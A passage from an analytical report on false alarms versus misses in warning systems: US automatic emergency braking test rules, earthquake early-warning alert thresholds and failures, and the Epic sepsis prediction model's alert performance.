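| Speeds at which the system must operate | 6 to 90 mph | 6 to 45 mph |
| Result required in the track tests | No contact, at speeds up to 62 mph (up to 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake) | No contact, in daylight and in darkness |
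| Runs allowed for each test | One | One |

In one of the hardest tests, the car follows another at 50 mph, at a gap as short as 12 metres, and the car in front brakes. Both cars start at the same speed, so the time to collision is initially infinite, and a system that relied on it alone would detect no danger. If the leading car brakes at 0.5 g, the following car has about 1.5 seconds to detect this and start braking at 0.9 g.

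These requirements go far beyond the industry's earlier commitment. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, that they would fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they have now met the last target. But a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that starts at 25 mph and hits a stationary vehicle at 15 mph can pass.

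Between 62 and 90 mph, FMVSS 127 requires the system to brake when a collision with a vehicle is "imminent", but no test checks whether the braking prevents the collision. Manufacturers petitioned for a definition of "imminent". NHTSA (2024) refused in its November reply, saying the word has its plain meaning. It also deleted the word from the test for vehicles ahead, to make clear that the test has no requirement for when the brakes come on. The standard doesn't specify when or how hard the car must brake, only that it must not touch the target.

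In the tested range, that rule still implies a latest moment to brake, which anyone can calculate using the method in the first table. Only two tests for false alarms limit how early the system may brake.

### The argument over contact

Manufacturers said that forbidding any contact would make cars brake from far away, before the danger was certain. Honda gave the example of a road that curves left past a car parked on the right. From a distance the parked car is straight ahead, although the driver is about to follow the curve. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main American lobby group, proposed a compromise for the pedestrian tests. Cars would have to avoid contact when travelling at up to 30 km/h (19 mph). At higher speeds they could hit the dummy, but at no more than 25 km/h (16 mph), which the Alliance said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%.

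NHTSA answered that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed, and that well-designed systems would not produce the false alarms manufacturers feared. It said a better system could work out the shape of the road and would receive more data as the car got closer. The extra data help only if they arrive before the latest moment to brake. But the agency was right that the trade-off isn't fixed. The manufacturers were describing a move along their existing ROC curve, while NHTSA was asking for systems good enough to reach a higher one.

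Allowing low-speed contact would also make little difference to when a car must brake. In their later petitions, manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). For a car braking from 50 mph at 0.9 g, that would postpone the latest moment to brake by 0.02 seconds. Even an allowance of 25 km/h would postpone it by only 0.12 seconds. Doubling the test speed from 25 to 50 mph makes it 0.63 seconds earlier, so the maximum test speed affects braking time far more than the ban on contact does.

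Inconsistent timing is a stronger objection. The Alliance pointed to agency tests of three vehicles at 10 to 25 mph, in which the time to collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car that starts braking 0.15 seconds too late at 50 mph hits the target at about 17 mph. If the variation is as large at high speed, a manufacturer has to set the system to brake at least that much earlier to be confident of passing, and so on even weaker evidence. NHTSA attributed the inconsistency to the fact that manufacturers had not designed these systems for the requirements, and expected it to shrink once they did.

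The test results available in 2024 partly supported both sides. None of the 11 vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research met every requirement for vehicles ahead. Of six 2023 models, one avoided contact at least once in every test with a vehicle ahead, but it did so in only two of five runs in the hardest version of the braking-car test. At least one of the six met all the pedestrian requirements. IIHS had found that 17% of the 2023 pedestrian systems it rated in daylight and 11% of those it rated at night avoided the dummy in every test. Systems improved quickly, however. NHTSA noted in its reply to the petitions that the share of vehicles avoiding contact in every run of IIHS's 43.5 mph test with a stationary vehicle rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 models.

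### Two tests for false alarms

The standard calls a false alarm a "false activation" and tests for it in two situations:

- **Steel plate.** Road crews cover trenches with steel plates, which have confused some sensors. The car drives at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a plate 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its lane.
- **Parked cars.** The car drives along an empty lane between two stationary dummy cars in the lanes on either side, 4.5 metres apart.

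In both tests the driver releases the accelerator when the collision warning sounds or at a time to collision of 2.1 seconds, whichever comes first. In some runs the driver also brakes at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. The automatic system may add no more than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's braking.

A deceleration of 0.25 g is a little over a quarter of full braking and takes about 5.5 mph off a car's speed in one second. The product-testing organization Consumer Reports wanted the limit set at zero, because passengers would notice 0.25 g and it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA replied that braking this light is unlikely to cause a crash, and that testers would struggle to distinguish still lighter braking from wind, tyre friction and engine drag. Both reasons are sensible, but the allowance means that a car could brake gently at every steel plate it met and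 still pass. That might be good design, since gentle braking on weak evidence gains time and does little harm, but the tests would not measure how often it happened.

Manufacturers and suppliers mostly opposed the tests. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the tests resembled real driving. The Alliance and a suppliers' association said that two situations predict little about false alarms on the road. Another group, ASC, pointed out that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and said this was why Europe's consumer rating programme has no such tests.

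NHTSA largely agreed that its two tests were limited, calling them a baseline that was "by no means comprehensive", but defended them as protection against the return of known faults. That is a fair reason to include the two tests, but it doesn't explain why NHTSA included no others. Porsche suggested using the tests in the equivalent United Nations regulation, which include a curved road and a turn. NHTSA accepted that these were relevant to real driving but kept its own tests. Honda had given a curved road as its example of where it expected the standard to cause a false alarm, so a test for that problem was already available.

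Drivers also can't opt out of the unnecessary braking that a low threshold causes. The standard allows the system to turn itself off in certain situations but forbids a switch solely for turning it off.

### What a pass proves

If a car fails a given test with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a streak only 5% likely:

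upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One pass is very weak evidence that a car brakes reliably. A car that collided with the test target in 19 out of 20 runs would still have a 5% chance of passing its only run. It takes 59 straight passes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. For any long streak of passes, the upper bound on the failure rate at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

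Manufacturers had asked for several attempts, for example a rule requiring five passes in seven runs, as in NHTSA's consumer rating programme. The agency acknowledged that repeated runs provide more statistical power, but decided that a mature technology should not need repeated attempts under ideal conditions. A single run is more lenient than the five-of-seven rule for an unreliable car. A car that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one run and a 23% chance of passing at least five out of seven. For a car that fails one run in ten, the chances are 90% and 97%.

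The rule is better at deterring manufacturers from selling unreliable systems than at measuring how reliable a system is. NHTSA expects a car to pass every run, however many the agency carries out, so a manufacturer can't rely on luck. A car needs a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 to have a 95% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. An outsider who sees one pass can't tell whether the manufacturer achieved that rate. Even five runs give only a rough estimate when the results are mixed. The 2023 car that succeeded in two of five attempts could have had a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

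Even 59 passes would be too few to test for false alarms. A driver who drives between parked cars ten times a day, in a car that brakes needlessly 5% of those times, would experience a false alarm every other day.

The relevant measure is false alarms per mile. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate after M miles without one is about 3/M. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 miles therefore takes about 300,000 miles without a false alarm. At that rate, a million cars each driven 12,000 miles a year would still brake needlessly 120,000 times a year.

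The rate of rear-end crashes gives an idea of how low the false-alarm rate should be. In 2019, US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, and Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles, which is about one such crash per 1.4 million miles. If a car has one false alarm over the same distance, about half of its emergency stops will be needless (somewhat fewer in practice, since many real emergencies never become police reports). Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 4 million miles without a false alarm. The miles have to be varied, because false alarms tend to recur at particular bends and bridges, and the count starts again when the software changes.

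### Evidence from the road

A test track can't provide that many miles, so evidence about false alarms has to come from the manufacturer's development work or from cars in use. NHTSA considered requiring either kind of evidence instead of its two tests, but rejected both options.

Under the first alternative, manufacturers would have kept records showing that they had followed recognised engineering standards for preventing unwanted braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF were in favour, and Volkswagen said that false alarms are easiest to prevent during development. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can foresee and document every false alarm. Fiat Chrysler said that a safety standard should apply to the finished car, not to how engineers developed it. NHTSA thought such records useful but preferred to test the product, and noted that it could demand the records in an investigation.

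The second was to have cars record key data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h (12 mph). The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, supported this because without data it would be extremely hard to tell whether a system had been engaged during a crash. Bosch replied that a recorder can't show whether the system's decision was reasonable, and Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store. The agency left the matter to a possible revision of its separate rules on event data recorders.

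Those recorders save the seconds before a crash, so they would generally not record needless braking that causes no collision. A December 2024 rule extends the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and increases the readings from two a second to ten. NHTSA has since proposed postponing that change from September 2027 to September 2028 and phasing it in.

The evidence on prevented crashes is much better. IIHS estimated in 2020 that automatic braking halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front, and in 2022 that pedestrian systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Those figures come from earlier systems whose thresholds the manufacturers had chosen. They don't measure the benefit of braking earlier at high speed, or how many crashes it might cause by surprising the driver behind. NHTSA estimated that the new standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries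 a year.

Defect law sets the legal limit on false alarms on the road. NHTSA warned that a vehicle with "excessive" false activations may have a safety defect, which could lead to a recall, but it did not say what rate is excessive. The agency relies heavily on drivers' complaints. In February 2022 it opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while driver-assistance features were on. It began investigating Honda's Accord and CR-V the same month. In April 2024 it upgraded the Honda case to an engineering analysis, which covered nearly 3 million vehicles and is the stage that can lead to a recall.

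The Tesla figures amount to about one complaint for every 1,200 cars. That is enough to justify an investigation, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, because most drivers who experience needless braking probably never report it, and some who complain may have misjudged a real hazard. An investigator can demand any data the manufacturer has kept, but without a recording requirement, the manufacturer decides what to keep.

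### The proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The group's president, John Bozzella, had already called NHTSA's refusal to relax it "a disastrous decision" that would endlessly frustrate drivers. The case was put on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard, and was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

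On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than before, and small ones until September 2032. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier the agency had cited rapid improvement, but in a test at 43.5 mph, below the new standard's top speeds, so both assessments may be correct.

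The proposal leaves the 2029 deadline in force until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency has allowed 60 days for comments and asked for data on false-positive braking, the dangers of unexpected braking and whether the standard is practicable. It is still collecting evidence on false alarms two and a half years after it set the limits on misses. The recording requirement it rejected would have started in 2029, too late to inform this decision, but the records could have shown how the standard affected false alarms.

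Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the requirements. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, argues that the 2024 rule gave manufacturers more than five years to prepare, almost three of which remain, and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars faster, since those cars depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay.

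The 90% figure is weak evidence that manufacturers could meet the original deadline, since a car can have automatic braking and still hit a stationary vehicle at 15 mph. The deaths that a delay could cause are a better argument for keeping the deadline. If the estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, building two model years without the standard would lead to up to about 720 more deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The number would be smaller if manufacturers kept improving their systems anyway, and smaller still if early braking at high speed caused other crashes.

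## Earthquake alerts: warning before the size is known

An earthquake warning system detects an earthquake that has already started and alerts people whom the shaking hasn't reached yet. Unlike an automatic brake, which reacts to an obstacle that is already its full size, the system often has to decide whether to send an alert while the earthquake is still growing.

### How an alert outruns the shaking

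An earthquake begins at one point on a fault, and the break, or *rupture*, spreads from there. Two main kinds of wave travel outwards. P-waves are faster and usually do little damage, while S-waves generally bring the strong shaking. Sensors near the starting point detect the P-waves, and a computer estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and sends out an electronic alert, which travels far faster than either wave.

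*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) uses speeds of 6 km per second for P-waves and 3.5 km per second for S-waves. If the nearest sensors are 18 km from the earthquake's starting point, the P-waves reach them after 3 seconds. If the system then takes 2 seconds to process the readings and 5 to deliver the alert, phones sound 10 seconds after the earthquake began. By then the S-waves have travelled 35 km, and everyone within that distance gets the alert too late. The table compares this with a more cautious system that spends another 5 seconds checking its estimate.

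| Distance from the start | S-waves arrive after | Warning, alert at 10 s | Warning, alert at 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14.3 s | 4.3 s | None |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 18.6 s | 13.6 s |
| 150 km | 42.9 s | 32.9 s | 27.9 s |

Each second of waiting adds 3.5 km to the radius of the circle that gets no warning, where the shaking is often worst. Following the standard advice to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on takes a median of 9 seconds, according to Marcou and colleagues. Even with the faster alert, only people more than about 67 km away have that much time.

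### Waiting for the earthquake to grow

Magnitude describes the whole earthquake, but an alert is useful only if it reflects the shaking where its recipient is. Seismologists measure that shaking as acceleration, in percent of g, or on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, where 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 7 is very strong.

*The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how early an ideal system could predict a given level of shaking. The system has the earthquake's location at once and operates without delays, but it can't predict how large the earthquake will become. In the model, a magnitude 5 earthquake ruptures for about 1 second, a magnitude 6.7 for about 8 seconds and a magnitude 8 for about 36 seconds. Ruptures build up and die down roughly symmetrically, so the system can determine an earthquake's size about halfway through its rupture.

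Minson and colleagues cite evidence from earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8 that large and small ones began in the same way. This counts against the argument, made by some seismologists, that the final magnitude can be determined from the first few seconds.

Suppose someone 65 km away wants a warning of shaking at 10% of g, about MMI 6. The system must wait 18 seconds to detect that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing, and the S-waves arrive after 18.6 seconds, which leaves less than a second of warning. If the same person accepts alerts for shaking at 2% of g, about MMI 4, an earthquake below magnitude 6.7 is enough. The system can detect that in under 4 seconds, which leaves more than 14 seconds of warning.

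An early warning helps a distant city most when the rupture starts far away and then travels towards it. Minson and colleagues modelled a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and travels down the San Andreas fault to San Francisco.

| Alert threshold in San Francisco | Time of alert | Magnitude so far | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of g | 20 s | 7.0 | 48 s |
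| 5% of g | 38 s | 7.4 | 33 s |
| 10% of g | 54 s | 7.6 | 19 s |
| 20% of g | 67 s | 7.7 | 8 s |

Most ruptures like this one would stop long before San Francisco, and people there would feel almost nothing. They can get the 48-second warning only if they accept an alarm every time such a rupture starts. Waiting in Wald's test reveals something that was already true when the test began, but if Minson and colleagues are right, the early readings of an earthquake can't show its final size, however good the sensors are.

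### Why the alert threshold belongs below the damage

A second paper, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), removes the timing problem by assuming that the final magnitude is available as soon as the rupture begins. Such a system still makes many errors, because actual shaking typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two. The paper simulates 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when the shaking exceeds 20% of g.

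How low the user should set the alert threshold depends on r, the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting. The share of losses that the alerts save is

hit rate × (1 − 1 / (r × share of alerts that are true)).

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the simulated results.

| Alert when the chance of damage reaches | Predicted shaking | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses saved, r = 100 | Losses saved, r = 5 |
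|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% of g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.2% of g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 6.4% of g | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

A policy of alerting when the predicted shaking reaches the damaging level misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Earthquakes one unit of magnitude smaller produce roughly half the shaking but are ten times as common. Most damaging shaking at any one place therefore comes from smaller earthquakes that shake the ground harder than expected.

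Taking cover takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury, so r is high and a very low threshold is worthwhile. The r = 5 column applies to the paper's hypothetical printing firm, which can prevent a $1,000 jam by spending $200 to stop its presses. Under the best-threshold rule from the start of this report, the firm should act at a 20% chance of damage. If it acts at 5%, false alarms cancel nearly all the benefit. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that alerts are suitable for reactors.

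In *How low should we alert*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom tested the idea on 143 past earthquakes. The thresholds that best balanced missed alerts against unnecessary ones also gave the longest warnings, and most of the unnecessary alerts went to places that would probably still feel some shaking.

### Do people stop responding?

The cost formula treats each false alarm separately. If people learn from false alarms to ignore later alerts, each one does more harm than taking a few seconds of their time under a table, and the best threshold is higher. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* raised this worry about the 2018 paper. Minson and colleagues suggest that unnecessary alerts might instead serve as drills.

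Most of the evidence comes from Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones to detect earthquakes. Google surveys people who receive an alert. Of more than 1.5 million respondents, 85% found the alert very helpful, as did 79% of those who felt no shaking (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*).

In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and other Google researchers (2026) analysed more detailed answers from users after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. People who felt no shaking rated the alert about as helpful as others did, but they were more likely to say they would trust the next alert less. Only 398 of them said this, while 1,022 said it made no difference. Loss of trust was far more common among people whose alert came after the shaking. A higher threshold intended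 to protect trust could therefore damage it by delaying alerts.

Complaints on social media were similar. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) examined 511 posts on X about the same earthquake and found 35 that criticised the system. Four said the warning was too short, and the rest came from people who had expected an alert and got none. Marcou and colleagues recount that public anger in 2019 over missing alerts for light shaking in Los Angeles led to lower alert thresholds.

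These results suggest that people resent a late or missing alert more than an unnecessary one, but they don't show how many unnecessary alerts people will tolerate. The respondents chose to answer, and answered soon after a real earthquake. Someone who had switched the alerts off after several false alarms wouldn't be among them. A better study would follow the same people through repeated false alarms and record whether they still took cover.

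Sending an alert can also cause harm. The 2025 earthquake injured at least 359 people in Istanbul, mostly through panic. Mousavi and colleagues could not determine whether alerts increased or reduced the panic.

### Who sets the thresholds

The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. Several partners deliver its alerts, and their thresholds differ, according to ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds*. The Japan Meteorological Agency, a government body, runs Japan's system. Google sets its own thresholds for the alerts that Android phones generate in 98 countries, but in the three US states Android passes on ShakeAlert's alerts.

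| System | Minimum magnitude | Expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| ShakeAlert, MyShake phone app | 4.5 | MMI 3 |
| ShakeAlert, government Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | A separate shaking limit also applies |
| Japan, rule as of 2018 | – | Above 4 on Japan's own scale, about MMI 6 to 7 |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | MMI 3 to 4 |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | MMI 5 |

The two Android alerts have different thresholds and also interrupt the user differently. "Take Action" fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification that doesn't override Do Not Disturb.

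Alert systems apply a magnitude threshold to the estimate available at the time. LAist describes an earthquake near Los Angeles that ShakeAlert first estimated at magnitude 5.0, just enough for a Wireless Emergency Alert, and soon lowered to 4.7. José Lara of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told LAist that the state wants alerts only for "consequential earthquakes".

USGS accepts the argument for alerting below the level of concern. Its *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for Alaska distinguishes a "target threshold", the strong shaking that people need to be warned about, from a lower "alert threshold". Google's "Take Action" rule has no such margin, because it covers only places where the system already predicts MMI 5.

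### Turkey, February 2023

Two earthquakes struck south-eastern Turkey on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 55,000 people. The first, of magnitude 7.8, came at 04:17. At that hour, only a "Take Action" alert would have woken people whose phones were on Do Not Disturb. Android's earthquake alert system was running, but it estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Google researchers and their collaborators described the failure in *Science* in 2025, and the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported the numbers. By then, Google had revised its algorithm and rerun the first earthquake through it.

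| Magnitude 7.8 earthquake | Sent at the time | Sent in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| "Take Action" alerts | 469 | 10 million |
| "Be Aware" alerts | About 500,000 | 67 million |

The replayed "Take Action" alerts would have given up to 35 seconds of warning. The system also underestimated the second earthquake, which had a magnitude of 7.5. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the system estimated 6.1 and then 6.3, and sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and just under 4 million "Be Aware" alerts.

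The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes that Google gave for the failure. The algorithm examined too short a stretch of data, which Neowin puts at 10 seconds. Too many phones supplied noisy readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. The system therefore applied its usual thresholds to a magnitude estimate that was about three units too low.

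Outsiders had little chance of discovering this. BBC reporters spent months in the affected towns looking for anyone who had received a "Take Action" alert before the first earthquake and found nobody. Google told them in 2023 that the system had "performed well". The company took more than two years to publish the count of 469. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was "really frustrated that it took so long".

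A system can be accurate on average and still fail this way. Stogaitis reports that the median error in Android's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so the median is almost no guide to the error for a magnitude 7.8.

### Nevada, December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The alert reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter to USGS published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). The letter also asked about the criteria for issuing alerts. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that it was the first "through and through false alert delivery".

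The preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) is that the system misclassified signals from five stations as an earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

Five agreeing stations are strong evidence if they fail independently, because five separate faults at the same moment would be extremely unlikely. But three of these stations shared a communications problem, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than three. Wald's test fails in the same way when its readings aren't independent.

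Raising the threshold would have been a poor remedy. A minimum magnitude high enough to block this alert would also block alerts for real earthquakes of magnitude 5.9, and a higher shaking threshold would only have shrunk the area that received it. USGS instead plans to change how its software recognises and handles false triggers, while keeping detection extremely fast. Waiting for more stations to agree would be simpler, but it is slow where stations are far apart. EPIC, one of ShakeAlert's algorithms, needs at least four stations. When Marcou and colleagues ran it on recordings of the two Turkish earthquakes, it took 4.6 seconds to issue its first alert for the first earthquake, where stations were dense, and 10.4 seconds for the second, where they were sparse.

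### What replaying old earthquakes can show

A replay feeds old recordings into a system as if they were arriving live, so engineers can test many thresholds on the same data. Marcou and colleagues replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake with three thresholds and added delivery delays based on the MyShake app's records.

| Result by alert threshold | MMI 3 | MMI 4 | MMI 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alerted where shaking reached MMI 7 | Almost all | Almost all | 48% |
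| People alerted where shaking reached MMI 5 | Almost all | Under 20% | None |
| Warning before S-waves at a station in Antakya | 25 s | 25 s | No alert |

EPIC's magnitude estimate never exceeded 6.7, because it uses at most four seconds of data from each station. The two lower thresholds largely made up for that error. Marcou and colleagues conclude that in large earthquakes a threshold of MMI 4 would protect people facing damaging shaking as well as MyShake's current threshold of MMI 3 does. That conclusion holds only if MMI 5 doesn't count as damaging, but elsewhere in the paper they call it potentially damaging.

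Lowering the threshold can't make up for a slow first estimate. In the replay of the second earthquake, that estimate took so long that about 30% of alerts to people facing shaking of MMI 8 or more came too late at all three thresholds. Delivery delays also made some alerts late. If the replay had ignored those delays, every alert sent for the first earthquake would have appeared to arrive in time.

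Google's replay is weaker evidence because its engineers tested the algorithm on the same earthquake they had studied to revise it. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash had the same flaw. A fairer test uses many earthquakes that weren't used in the revision. *How Often Can Earthquake Early Warning Systems Alert Sites* (2020), for example, tested three algorithms on 219 strong Japanese earthquakes.

Alerts can disturb the readings of the phones that receive them, a problem fixed stations don't have. On the night of the 2023 recordings, 469 phones sounded the loud alarm. If 10 million had done so, many would have vibrated and many owners would have grabbed them, changing the later readings. Mousavi and colleagues suspect that people handling their phones after the 2025 alerts contributed to a low estimate for an aftershock two minutes later.

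Replaying earthquakes also can't reproduce a false alert like Nevada's, which went out when there was no earthquake. To estimate how often such alerts occur, engineers have to run the system on long stretches of ordinary recordings, including days when equipment failed. No replay shows whether people would have woken up, taken cover or ignored the alert.

The April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul tested Android's system after Google had begun revising it. The first "Be Aware" alert went out within 6 seconds, and timely alerts covered areas where 90% of the people who felt the earthquake lived. The estimated magnitude reached 6.04, close to the true 6.2. But of the roughly 8 million people exposed to shaking of MMI 5 or more, only about 1% were in areas that received a "Take Action" alert, and it came 7 to 18 seconds late. Because of the small underestimate, most of the "Take Action" zone was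 out at sea. A lower alert threshold would have extended the zone inland but caused more unnecessary alarms. Most of those who missed the stronger alert had already received a "Be Aware" notification, which was useful at 12:49 in the afternoon but would not have woken most people at night.

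## Hospital sepsis warnings: a fixed threshold whose effects changed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which they need to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis has no clear starting moment. A racing pulse may be an early sign of it or of something much less serious, and doctors are often sure only afterwards. Treating everyone who might have it would give many people antibiotics they don't need and take staff away from patients who are really ill.

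### How a score becomes an alert

More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a logistic regression. The model multiplies items in the patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

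Unlike Wald's test, the model keeps no running total of evidence, so each new score is another chance for a false alarm. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores.

Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, the hospital operations committee chose 6. Kamran and colleagues don't report how the committee weighed false alarms against misses.

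### Michigan's test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of those stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results, and *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) adds the share of patients flagged. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

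| Result at a threshold of 6 | Michigan's test |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | 33% |
| False-alarm rate (one minus the "specificity" of 83%) | 17% |
| Stays with an alert | 18% |
| Alerts that were right | 12% |
| AUC, at any threshold | 0.63 |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria similar to those of federal health agencies and counted only scores from before patients met those criteria.

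Epic replied that the team had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. The company told Jercich that a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, and that each health system has to set its own. But Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

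The hit rate and false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 0.5, lower than the 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until it flagged only 5% of patients without sepsis would have reduced the hit rate to about 13%, and about 85% of the alerts would still have been false.

On the same assumption, 6 was the best threshold for someone who considered a miss about ten times as bad as a false alarm. That judgment is defensible if alerts lead to earlier treatment. But Epic estimated that the model would have found only 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Staff would have had to check 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Since the model flagged about 6,900 stays, they would have had to check about 38 to find one they might have missed.

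### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, before it published those results, Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They collected the model's scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri and counted how often a score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows weekly averages, starting from the day of each system's first COVID-19 case.

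| Days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The threshold stayed at 6, and the model's weights did not change.

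The first change was in the patient mix. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the patients lost in the first two weeks would have triggered an alert, the share with alerts would have risen from 9% to 13%, close to the 15% the study found. But losing patients can't increase the number of alerts. From day 14 to day 35, the number of patients barely changed while daily alerts rose by 44%, so the patients must have been sicker than before, or the model must at least have scored them as sicker.

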